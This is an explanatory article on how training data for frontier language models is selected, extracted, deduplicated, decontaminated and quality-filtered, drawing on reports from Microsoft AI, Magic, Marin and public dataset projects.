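# Training data for frontier AI models: how it is chosen, generated and compressed, and why the methods are hard to copy

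## What a training run consumes, and how to tell whether better data helped

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it by running a very large body of text, the corpus, through the network and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The training data of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, is the text its developer chooses for this purpose. It includes web pages, program code, books, scientific papers and often text that other models wrote. Developers extract the readable text from web pages, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much code to include relative to prose and how often to repeat the best material. These choices have a large effect on the finished model.

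"Data magic" is an informal name for the part of this know-how that companies do not publish. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024), it is concentrated in a few organisations because few can afford many data experiments at realistic scale, and many of those that can do not share what they find. Leavitt made the same complaint in a 2025 talk, *Automated Curation of Foundation-Scale Pretraining Datasets*, but was presenting a data pipeline for everyone outside the largest laboratories and so had a reason to stress the gap.

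Judging any of these methods requires some vocabulary and a way to measure whether one body of text is better training data than another, which is harder than it sounds.

### Tokens, loss and bits per byte

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report on the reasoning model of the same name, is one of the few detailed accounts of training from a large company, and it describes a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. At each position in a document, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then checks which token follows and changes the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, to give that token a higher probability. This is called next-token prediction,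 and it makes up nearly all of the first and longest part of training.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.39 for a probability of 25%, 0.01 for 99%, and 0 for 100%. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better.

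Average loss per token is an unfair way to compare models with different tokenizers, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make. Bits per byte corrects for this by measuring the loss against the length of the text in bytes. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 on tokens that average four bytes, and another has a loss of 2.4 on tokens that average five. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts the losses to 2.89 and 3.46 bits per token. Dividing again by the bytes per token gives 0.72 and 0.69 bits per byte, so the second model predicts better despite its higher loss per token. Some kinds of text are also much easier to predict than others. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a small company that builds coding models, reports that the base version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro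 scores 0.202 bits per byte on private code and 0.404 on recent research papers.

### Stages, sources and passes

Training has three stages. Microsoft pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens, in sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens from a more selective mixture with a larger share of science, mathematics and code, and lengthened the sequences to 65,536 and then 262,144 tokens. In post-training, the last stage, the model attempts tasks over thousands of steps, and a reinforcement-learning program rewards it for good results. Pretraining accounted for about nine-tenths of the text that Microsoft's model processed before post-training, and most public research on data also concerns that stage.

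Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2008. Albalak and colleagues put its size at around 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes as of November 2023, with three to five billion new pages added each month. Microsoft uses it along with its own crawler.

One full pass over a dataset is an epoch. A single run usually mixes sources with very different epoch counts. Microsoft's run, for example, made about five passes over its mathematics data on average and used only about half of its general web text.

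### What a run costs

The compute used in pretraining is usually approximated as 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Only active parameters count because most of the large models discussed here are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. According to Magic, the 6 arises because predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. The formula omits work that grows with document length, such as attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. Magic accepts this omission because that work is a minority of the total and few developers publish the details needed to calculate it.

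Microsoft's base model has about 35 billion active parameters out of roughly a trillion. Its pretraining run therefore cost

6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

The table compares this with four open-weight models whose active parameter counts Magic calculated from the published files. The last column is tokens divided by active parameters.

| Base model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOPs | Tokens per active parameter |
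|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 860 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.9 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | about 680 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.3 billion | 32 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | about 2,400 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 31.7 billion | 15.5 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | about 490 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55.0 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | about 360 |

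### Scaling laws, and why models train on so much text

If a developer keeps the recipe fixed and spends more compute, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Microsoft AI fits it with

L = A × C^(−a) + E,

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes, since even a perfect predictor could not know which of several sensible words an author went on to choose. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. A sets its size and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks.

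The curve depends on an earlier decision about how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more text. Until 2022 developers mostly chose the bigger model. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) recounts that most large models of the time were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that a model with twice the parameters should be trained on about twice the tokens. This led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat several much larger models.

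Hardly anyone follows the rule now. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gathers parameter and training-token counts for 257 base models. The median mixture-of-experts model trained on 1,640 tokens per active parameter. Dense models use all their parameters on every token. Their median was 210 tokens per parameter for models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and about 6,800 for those with fewer than 1 billion.

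This is because Hoffmann's rule minimises the compute used in training and ignores the compute used to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a developer who expects many requests uses extra compute in training to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run, as Meta did with its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Microsoft's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs would train a dense model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. Microsoft's actual model uses between six and seven times fewer parameters on each token, which reduces the compute per generated token by the same factor, but it needed between six and seven times more training text. (The comparison is rough, because the rule comes from dense models.) Running a model takes about 2 × N operations per token, against 6 ×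 N in training, so once a model has processed three times its training tokens in service, serving it has used as much compute as pretraining it.

Reinforcement learning and heavy sampling also favor training past the old ratio, since both have a model write a great many answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when a developer plans to draw many answers to each question, training far past that ratio becomes the best use of the combined budget for training and sampling. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended ratio of 20. The same paper mistakenly describes it as trained at about 290 times the recommended ratio.

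This is usually called "overtraining", which is slightly misleading because the model keeps improving, though by less than a larger model would have with the same training compute. Overtraining requires much more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 35 billion parameters would need 0.7 trillion tokens, and its developer could be very selective about them. At 30 trillion tokens, the developer has to replace every discarded document with other text or with another pass over what remains.

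### Efficiency gain

Suppose a developer trains two models the same way, one on the old corpus and one on a new corpus, and the new one ends with slightly lower loss. The difference in loss means little by itself, so Microsoft converts it into compute. It fits the scaling law to a series of baseline models, uses the fit to estimate how much compute the baseline recipe would need to reach the new model's loss, and divides that by the compute the new model used. The result is the efficiency gain, which other writers call a compute multiplier. A value of 1.3 means the old recipe would need 30% more compute to reach the same loss.

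Take an exponent a of 0.05, a round figure for illustration, and let the new corpus lower the reducible loss by 1% at equal compute. The baseline would have to multiply its compute by some factor k to catch up. Because reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), k has to satisfy k^(−0.05) = 0.99, so

k = 0.99^(−1/0.05) = 0.99^(−20) ≈ 1.22.

A 1% improvement is thus equivalent to about 22% more compute. Because the curve is so flat, halving the reducible loss with compute alone would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much.

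The conversion also turns small errors in measured loss into large errors in the estimated compute gain. If the total loss is 2.000 and 1.5 of that is irreducible, the 22% gain corresponds to a drop to 1.995, which is small enough that random variation between runs could matter. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the same 1% reduction in reducible loss would correspond to a gain of only 11%, so a multiplier is hard to interpret without the curve used to calculate it.

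The result also depends on which resource is measured. Microsoft compared its network layout with a more common one and found that the common layout was slightly ahead in FLOPs, at 1.03, but well behind in training time on Microsoft's hardware, at 0.82. The formula counts only training compute, so it leaves out the compute used to filter a corpus, or to generate one with a model, unless someone adds it.

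*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and public corpora from 2019 to 2025. At its largest budget, the newest corpus gave a multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest design gave a multiplier of 3.7. That budget was 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 600,000 times less than Microsoft's run, and the experimenters suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text as well as good text. They also point out that much work on model design went into making huge runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't measure.

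### The scaling ladder

Only small experiments are cheap enough to run in large numbers, and their results often fail to carry over to larger models. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones. So developers test a change on a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size trained in the same way, and check whether the gain persists as the models get larger.

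Microsoft's ladder has eight model sizes, from 365 million active parameters to about 36 billion. The number of layers determines nearly everything else about each model, so the models differ only in size. All the models in one test are trained on the same number of tokens per active parameter. A change that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next test. Magic trains three models per change, spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change if a curve fitted to their results predicts a benefit at full size.

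Most of Microsoft's architecture tests use 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, compared with 500 to 1,000 in a typical main run. Microsoft calls the lower range near the Chinchilla optimum, although Chinchilla's figure was 20. The most likely explanation is that a mixture-of-experts model can store far more than you would expect from its active parameters, but Microsoft does not state this explicitly.

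Testing data requires two extra precautions. The first is to test each source both alone and in the full mixture. To measure what a single source contributes, Microsoft raises it to half of the mixture and trains a model from scratch. A real run combines that source with hundreds of others, some of which may teach the same things, so Microsoft tests it again inside the full mixture on the ladder. The second precaution is to match how often data is repeated. A short run may use only a fraction of a small, excellent dataset, while the full run would go through it five times, so the small model's results would make the dataset look better than it is. Microsoft shrinks the sources in its ladder runs so that the small models repeat them about as often as the final one will. In an earlier model generation, Microsoft had assumed that the better of two mixtures at small scale would stay better at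 large scale, but their ranking reversed on a test of science text. It then came to rely on the ladder for comparing whole mixtures, and its later studies track how each candidate scales from rung to rung.

### Why loss, and on which text

Microsoft scores all these experiments by loss on held-out text, which it keeps out of training. It has nearly 40 sets of this text, and nobody outside the company could have trained on most of them. They include code and pull requests from private company projects, and worked solutions to advanced mathematics problems that it paid a vendor to produce. Microsoft gives several reasons for avoiding public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, in daily work.

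One problem with benchmarks is that many take a lot of compute, because the model must write out long answers and sometimes a second model must grade them, whereas measuring loss uses the same operation as training. Problems with format are harder to notice. Multiple-choice tests require the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which tends to appear only in surprisingly large models, so a small model may have learned the fact and still score at chance. In one coding benchmark, the prompt and the problems mark line endings differently, and how models respond to the inconsistency depends on what their training data contained. Loss is steadier because the model always predicts from the correct preceding text, so an early mistake doesn't carry over into later predictions.

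Test questions can also leak into the training data. Public benchmarks appear all over GitHub, often with solutions attached. Microsoft noticed that some data meant for coding also raised scores on obscure general knowledge, which is hard to explain unless the test had got into the training set. It removes the leaked questions it can find but describes its methods as imperfect, which is why it uses private test sets.

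The case against benchmarks has weakened. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports 130 experiments at Apple in which accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks followed its own simple scaling law when the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. Extrapolations to budgets up to 6.7 times larger missed by two percentage points on average. That is good enough for forecasting how a recipe will do when scaled up, but it seems too coarse for choosing between two corpora whose losses differ in the third decimal place.

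Loss is also an imperfect measure, because it is lower when the training data resembles the test text. A model trained on many forum posts will do well on held-out forum posts. *pretraining progress is mostly data* used benchmarks instead because each model had a different training corpus, and its experimenters saw no text on which losses could be compared fairly. A low loss also doesn't guarantee a good finished model. In Magic's measurements, the base models of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro are nearly level on code and research papers, and Nemotron is clearly ahead on worked mathematics, at 0.619 bits per byte against 0.678. But the finished Nemotron solved only 27% of hard competition problems, while the finished DeepSeek solved 65%. Magic suspects that NVIDIA's post-training was weaker. This is plausible, and would mean that the base model was fine. Microsoft says it is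 an open problem which pretraining measurements best predict the final result.

A developer with 40 losses still needs a single number to steer by, and Microsoft publishes its formula. It divides each loss by that of a fixed reference model, averages within five categories, and combines them:

Target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual text.

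The weights depend on what the model is for. Lower scores are better here, so if a dataset lowered the coding score by 1% and raised the multilingual score by 5%, the target would fall by about 0.25% under these weights and Microsoft would take the dataset. With equal weights, the target would rise by 0.8%, and a company building a translation service would be right to reject it.

Real corpora behave like this too. The Pile, a public collection from the early 2020s, draws on 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions, patents and code. In the experiment on Patel's site, it scored well below the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages popular on Reddit. The experimenters attribute this to their benchmarks, which were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, for which patents are poor preparation. Magic's multipliers also vary by subject within a single model.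 Measured against DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic's recipe is worth 120 times the compute on computer science papers and 21 times on mathematics papers.

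## Turning raw web pages into clean, unduplicated text

Most of what a crawler fetches never reaches the model. Microsoft AI's own crawler fetched about 1.2 trillion web pages for MAI-Thinking-1, of which about 190 billion remained when the company began scoring pages for quality.

| After this step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawling and text extraction | 1.2 trillion |
| Removing blocklisted sites, adult content, policy violations and overlap with the PDF collection | 794 billion |
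| Removing exact duplicates | 423 billion |
| Removing near-duplicates | 190 billion (73.4 billion in English) |

Duplicates thus account for about 600 billion of the removed pages, and content rules for about 400 billion. Microsoft put Common Crawl through the same steps, starting with roughly 300 billion pages. Keeping only the latest version of the page at each address left about 100 billion. Filtering, deduplication and a comparison with Microsoft's own crawl reduced that to 24.2 billion.

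Microsoft also tries to keep out text written by AI, which is now common on the web. Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on samples from Common Crawl (*Methodology*, 2026). Among pages in the July 2026 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. Detectors are unreliable on single pages. When Pew compared two from the same company, they agreed on 96% of pages, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Microsoft scores pages with its own detector, inspects sites by hand and drops whole domains with a lot of AI text. Dropping whole domains seems sensible, since errors on single pages partly cancel out over a site.

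### Extracting the text

A web page arrives as HTML, the markup that browsers turn into a visible page. The useful text is mixed with menus, cookie notices and scripts, and a program called an extractor tries to separate it out. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version of its archive, but it is a poor starting point. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), a public project for comparing training datasets, documents in that version are at least twice as long as those from dedicated extractors, and much of the extra text is navigation bars and copyright notices. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models on both kinds of text, and the model trained on the dedicated extractor's text did clearly better.

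Public projects mostly choose between three extractors: jusText, Trafilatura and Resiliparse. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on text that had not been quality-filtered. Trafilatura's text gave a higher average benchmark score than Resiliparse's, 0.433 against 0.409, but Trafilatura took seven times as long and produced about a third less English text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran the output of all three through a full filtering pipeline before training and found that none was consistently best. The filtering probably removes much of the junk that a looser extractor lets through.

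Although the scores were similar, the sets of pages that survived filtering were very different. Of the pages that passed the filter in at least one version, 61% passed in only one. When Li and colleagues pooled the survivors and loosened the filter for two of the extractors, they got 71% more tokens than from Resiliparse alone, or 58% more after another round of deduplication, with no loss on standard benchmarks. A developer who needs 30 trillion tokens could get a lot of extra text this way without crawling new pages.

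General extractors do worst on mathematics, code and tables, which developers of reasoning models particularly want. jusText cuts a page into blocks and scores each by its length, its share of links and how many common words such as "the" and "of" it contains. Code and tables contain few common words, so jusText tends to discard them as clutter. Trafilatura keeps some code but can merge lines and strip indentation, which may break a Python program. Mathematics is also hard to extract because websites encode it in several ways. In MathML, one of the standard formats, the fraction ½ is a pair of tags around a 1 and a 2, so a program that only strips the tags leaves "12". Microsoft AI found that many off-the-shelf extractors drop equations and code while keeping the sentences around them.

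Li and colleagues measured how the choice of text extractor affects what a model learns from tables and code. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on mixtures in which one-fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's text scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for Trafilatura's and 1.6% for jusText's. A model trained without these pages scored 1.1%. The differences for code were smaller. Late in training, adding code pages extracted with Resiliparse raised the average coding score from 22.5% to 25.0%, while the jusText version of those pages lowered it to 21.4%. In models trained from scratch, the code pages did not help, whichever extractor was used.

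Microsoft AI therefore treats different sites differently. Trafilatura handles ordinary pages. Sites in a standard format get a parser that follows the format's structure, and engineers write extractors by hand for valuable sites with a consistent layout of their own. Pages about science, mathematics and code go through a separate process. Software converts the various notations for equations into one and splits each page into sections, with each equation or code block as its own unit. A language model then marks every section as "keep" or "remove". The model cannot add or change words, which matters because Microsoft chose to pretrain without text from language models. This process produced 680 billion tokens of English text, 76 billion of them related to mathematics.

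For Wikipedia, Microsoft trains on wikitext, the raw markup that editors type. Existing converters often damage elements such as infoboxes, the panels of key facts beside an article. Microsoft reports better results with the raw markup but gives no figures. Wikitext is about three times as long as the converted text, so each article takes about three times the training compute, part of which goes into predicting brackets and template names. The extra compute is negligible because Wikipedia is such a small part of a 30-trillion-token run, but it would be substantial if the whole web corpus tripled in length.

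PDFs need the most work, because the format records where characters go on a page and often nothing about paragraphs or reading order. Microsoft collected about 10 billion PDFs and cut them to 620 million using checks on their embedded text that took little computation. It then ran optical character recognition, which reads text from an image of the page. It also rejoined hyphenated words, repaired tables and equations, and deleted page headers and the reference lists of academic papers. The result was 1.8 trillion tokens in English and 1.85 trillion in other languages.

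### From repeated lines to exact copies

Developers remove duplicates because a model trained on the same text too often tends to memorise it, and because each copy takes the place of new text. The smallest duplicates are single lines, such as the headers and footers that recur on every page of a site. To remove them, Microsoft counts how often each line occurs within and across documents and deletes the repetitive ones.

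Longer passages, such as quotations, announcements or copied code, also recur inside otherwise different documents. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that checks on whole documents miss these. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for them with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Sorting puts identical passages next to each other, so software can find them without comparing every passage with every other.

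Microsoft AI finds exact copies of whole documents by converting the text to lower case, trimming the spaces and computing a hash, a short fingerprint that is identical for identical text. It then keeps one document per fingerprint. This is fast, and it removed 371 billion pages, nearly half of those that had passed the content rules. But changing a single word gives a completely different fingerprint, so a news story that ten sites publish under ten slightly different headlines counts as ten documents.

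### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Comparing every pair among 423 billion pages is impossible. The usual solution is MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar documents without comparing all the pairs. With the settings that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb, a public web corpus from the company Hugging Face, it works as follows:

1. Cut each document into overlapping sequences of five words. "The cat sat on the mat" contains two of them. From here on, the document is simply the set of its sequences.
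2. Apply a hash function that turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and keep only the smallest number. Do this with 112 different hash functions. The 112 smallest numbers form the document's signature.
3. Divide the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. Software finds these matches by sorting the documents by band.
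5. Join matching documents into clusters and keep one document, chosen at random, from each.

The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. It is also the probability that the two documents have the same smallest number under a given hash function. This is because each sequence that occurs in either document is equally likely to get the smallest number overall, and the documents share that number only if the sequence occurs in both.

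With r numbers per band, a whole band agrees with probability s^r and fails to agree with probability 1 − s^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of catching the pair is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

For r = 8, b = 14 and a similarity of s = 0.8, s^r is 0.168. The chance that none of the 14 bands match is 0.832^14 ≈ 0.08, so the method catches about 92% of such pairs. At a similarity of 0.5, s^r is 0.0039, and the method catches about 5%.

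*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier web corpus, used 450 bands of 20. That takes 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112 and gives a sharper cutoff:

| Similarity | Caught with 14 bands of 8 | Caught with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

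Microsoft's threshold of 0.8 is stricter than it sounds, because each changed word alters five sequences. Replacing about 22 scattered words in a 1,000-word article lowers its similarity to the original to 0.8. Replacing about 66 lowers it to 0.5, where both settings miss nearly all such copies.

Clustering can also group texts that are not very similar to each other, because if A and B both match C, all three land in the same cluster. To guard against this, the software described in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) computes the true similarity of each matching pair. If that is above 0.8, it also compares the texts by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and it counts them as duplicates only if they pass this check too. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* also verifies the true similarity.

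### Duplicates that share few phrases

Some websites generate millions of pages from one template. A calculator site may have a page for 17% of 340 and another for 18% of 340, each with its own table of sums. The changing numbers break up the five-word sequences that MinHash compares, so it may measure little similarity between the pages. Microsoft AI reduces each page to its most frequent tokens, which leaves a skeleton of the template, and looks for near-duplicates among the skeletons.

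Other documents have the same content even though nobody copied anything. Thousands of students, for example, have done the standard exercise of writing code to visit every node of a binary search tree, and their solutions are much alike. To find such semantic duplicates, Microsoft uses a small model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then keeps a limited number of documents from each cluster of similar embeddings.

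These duplicates seem to matter more for more capable models. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured the direction in which each of 1,000 web texts would push a model's parameters during training. For weak models, the directions for a text and its translation were no more similar than those for two unrelated English texts. For more capable models they were much closer, so a translation acted more like a second copy. Larger corpora also contain more of these duplicates. In samples from a set of 192 million documents, similarity between nearest neighbors rose slowly with sample size up to about a million documents and much faster beyond ten million.

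A small test run can therefore miss the problem, because its model is weak and its sample is small. Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats in their training runs as a worst-case substitute for semantic duplicates, so they did not measure the harm from semantic duplicates directly. But Microsoft suspects that two science sources with many near-duplicates caused the reversal described earlier, in which the mixture that did better in small tests did worse at large scale. These sources made up 11.8% of the losing mixture and 0.3% of the winning one.

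### Where to look for copies, and which one to keep

Deduplicating each source separately is simplest, but it leaves duplicates of any page that two sources share. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) therefore argues for comparing all sources together. Penedo and colleagues did this across 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, working backwards from the newest and removing from each older snapshot whatever a newer one contained. This cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on it was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave a clearly better model.

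In a snapshot from 2013, they then found that the 10% they had kept was worse training data than the 90% they had removed. The kept text included more advertisements and lists of keywords. A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots, while much of what appears only once is junk. Without deduplication across snapshots, the good pages get extra weight by accident.

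This is an argument against deduplicating everything only if the developer does nothing to restore that weight. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, recommends removing duplicates across the whole corpus and then repeating the material that deserves it. Microsoft does much the same and reports that rigorous deduplication consistently improved its models. Penedo and colleagues, by contrast, trained on a random sample with only basic filtering.

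They also suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the last few copies of a page can do harm. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* may do something in between, perhaps unintentionally. It removes exact copies everywhere but looks for near-duplicates only within each of 32 groups of documents. If documents are assigned to groups at random, two versions of a page land in the same group only about 3% of the time, while 100,000 versions are reduced to about 32.

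Microsoft AI ranks all its datasets in a fixed drop order, and when two of them share a document, it keeps the document only in the higher-ranked one. This affects any test of what a dataset is worth. Suppose a mathematics collection ranks above a general web crawl, and an engineer improves the collection's extractor so that it picks up a million good pages the crawl already had. Those pages are then dropped from the crawl, so in the next test the mathematics collection looks better and the crawl looks worse, although the company has no more text than before.

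This can also mislead a developer deciding whether to drop the mathematics collection. If the test removes the collection after deduplication, the pages it shared with the crawl are lost too, and the collection looks indispensable. Running deduplication again without the collection keeps the crawl's copies of those pages, so dropping it does less harm.

### Removing test questions

Decontamination means removing leaked test questions from the corpus. Microsoft AI removes all text collected from Hugging Face's website, where researchers share datasets, and from its mirrors. It also searches all its sources for benchmark text using sequences of 20 words or tokens, with a similarity threshold of 80%. For code, it removes every pull request that appears in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software repairs.

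Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has a simpler rule. Its software removes any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark's answers (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*), so a single stock phrase can cause the loss of a long, useful document. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) uses a similar rule for synthetic textbooks. Because a match may be only a stock phrase, it treats its counts as upper bounds on the number of leaked test items. Microsoft's threshold is less likely to remove useful documents, but if it applies to whole documents, it would miss a single test question in the middle of a long page.

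Neither rule works well against reworded test questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus translated into 36 languages, warns that translation defeats them too. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data for examples that match a test question in content but not in wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python tasks, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. A 13-word rule removed 6.1% of the CodeForces matches and 0.1% of the MBPP matches. Combining all the methods they tried removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

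Some of these matches are hard to call leaks. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain functions that do this. Removing them all would mean removing ordinary code. Still, such matches can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which 4 in every 10,000 items were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. They estimate that such duplicates occur naturally at this rate. The models' scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR questions they had not seen in any form. Because the researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR itself, the experiment shows the possible effect of contamination at that rate but doesn't measure its effect on Olmo's score.

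The same search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. This was a mistake, and Olmo 3's developers have since fixed it.

### Marin's counts

Held gives figures for Marin's whole pipeline as of September 2026. The pipeline started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 2.33 billion documents (12%) and 2.13 trillion tokens (8%). Decontamination removed another 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the original total. That left roughly 23.1 trillion tokens for Marin's mixture experiments.

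Deduplication accounts for more than 99% of the tokens that the software removes. Held writes in a caption that the software "removes most tokens during deduplication", which fits the counts only if it means most of the removed tokens, not most of the corpus.

Microsoft found far more duplicates, about three-quarters of the pages in its crawl that passed the content rules. The main reason is probably that Microsoft began with raw pages, while Marin began with datasets that Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and others had already cleaned. Even so, Marin's 8% is surprisingly low, given that many of its datasets come from the same Common Crawl archive. The low overlap Li and colleagues found between extractors may explain part of it, since publishers who process the same archive with different extractors keep different pages.

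## Scoring documents and deciding which to keep

Even after cleaning and deduplication, web text includes spam, product listings and pages of keywords alongside good explanations. Developers therefore score every document and usually keep only those above a threshold. Scoring has to use little compute because it runs on every document, including those that are discarded. Methods range from counting characters to running a language model on each page.

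### Hand-written rules

The filters that take the least computation count surface features. DeepMind's rules for Gopher, a 2021 language model, require a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of three to ten characters, and at least two words from a short list that includes "the", "of" and "with". An engineer reads some bad pages, thinks of a rule that would catch them and picks a cutoff, without training a model. Ordinary processors can then apply the rule to trillions of words.

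These tests let through fluent spam and reject good text in an unusual format. To remove stray program code from C4, an early web corpus, Google researchers dropped every page that contained a curly bracket. That was reasonable for a corpus of ordinary prose, but the same rule would remove many programming tutorials from a coding model's training data. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) describe a large web corpus from NVIDIA. They relied less on hand-written rules, as one way to keep more text without losing accuracy.

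### Small classifiers

To build a classifier, a developer usually takes a small set of documents it considers good and a similar number of random web pages, and trains a small model to tell the two apart. A new document's score is the model's estimate of how likely it is to belong to the good set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3, Meta's first LLaMA and Google's PaLM among the models whose web text was filtered this way. For LLaMA, the good set was Wikipedia.

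DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is now the usual point of comparison. Its classifier uses fastText, which gives each word a learned list of numbers, averages the lists over the document and computes the score from the average. This ignores nearly all word order, but it is fast enough to score the whole web. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that DCLM's examples of good text are synthetic instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset for training chatbots, and popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Neither source resembles an encyclopedia. DCLM kept roughly the top-scoring tenth of its text.

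DCLM's developers found these examples by trial and error, checking one candidate set after another against benchmarks, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). To measure how much the choice matters, Mizrahi and colleagues at Apple used their own ranking method to select web text that resembled various sources, and trained a model on each selection.

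| Web text selected to resemble | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 52.3 |
| Scientific preprints | 52.6 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| Nothing (no selection) | 56.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 56.3 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 60.2 |
| Computer-generated school mathematics problems | 60.4 |

Selecting for Wikipedia, the older standard, made no difference, and selecting for GitHub did harm. It is not clear why school mathematics problems make such good examples. Their question-and-answer format does not seem to be enough to explain it, even though most of the benchmarks consist of questions, because Stack Exchange has the same format and barely helped.

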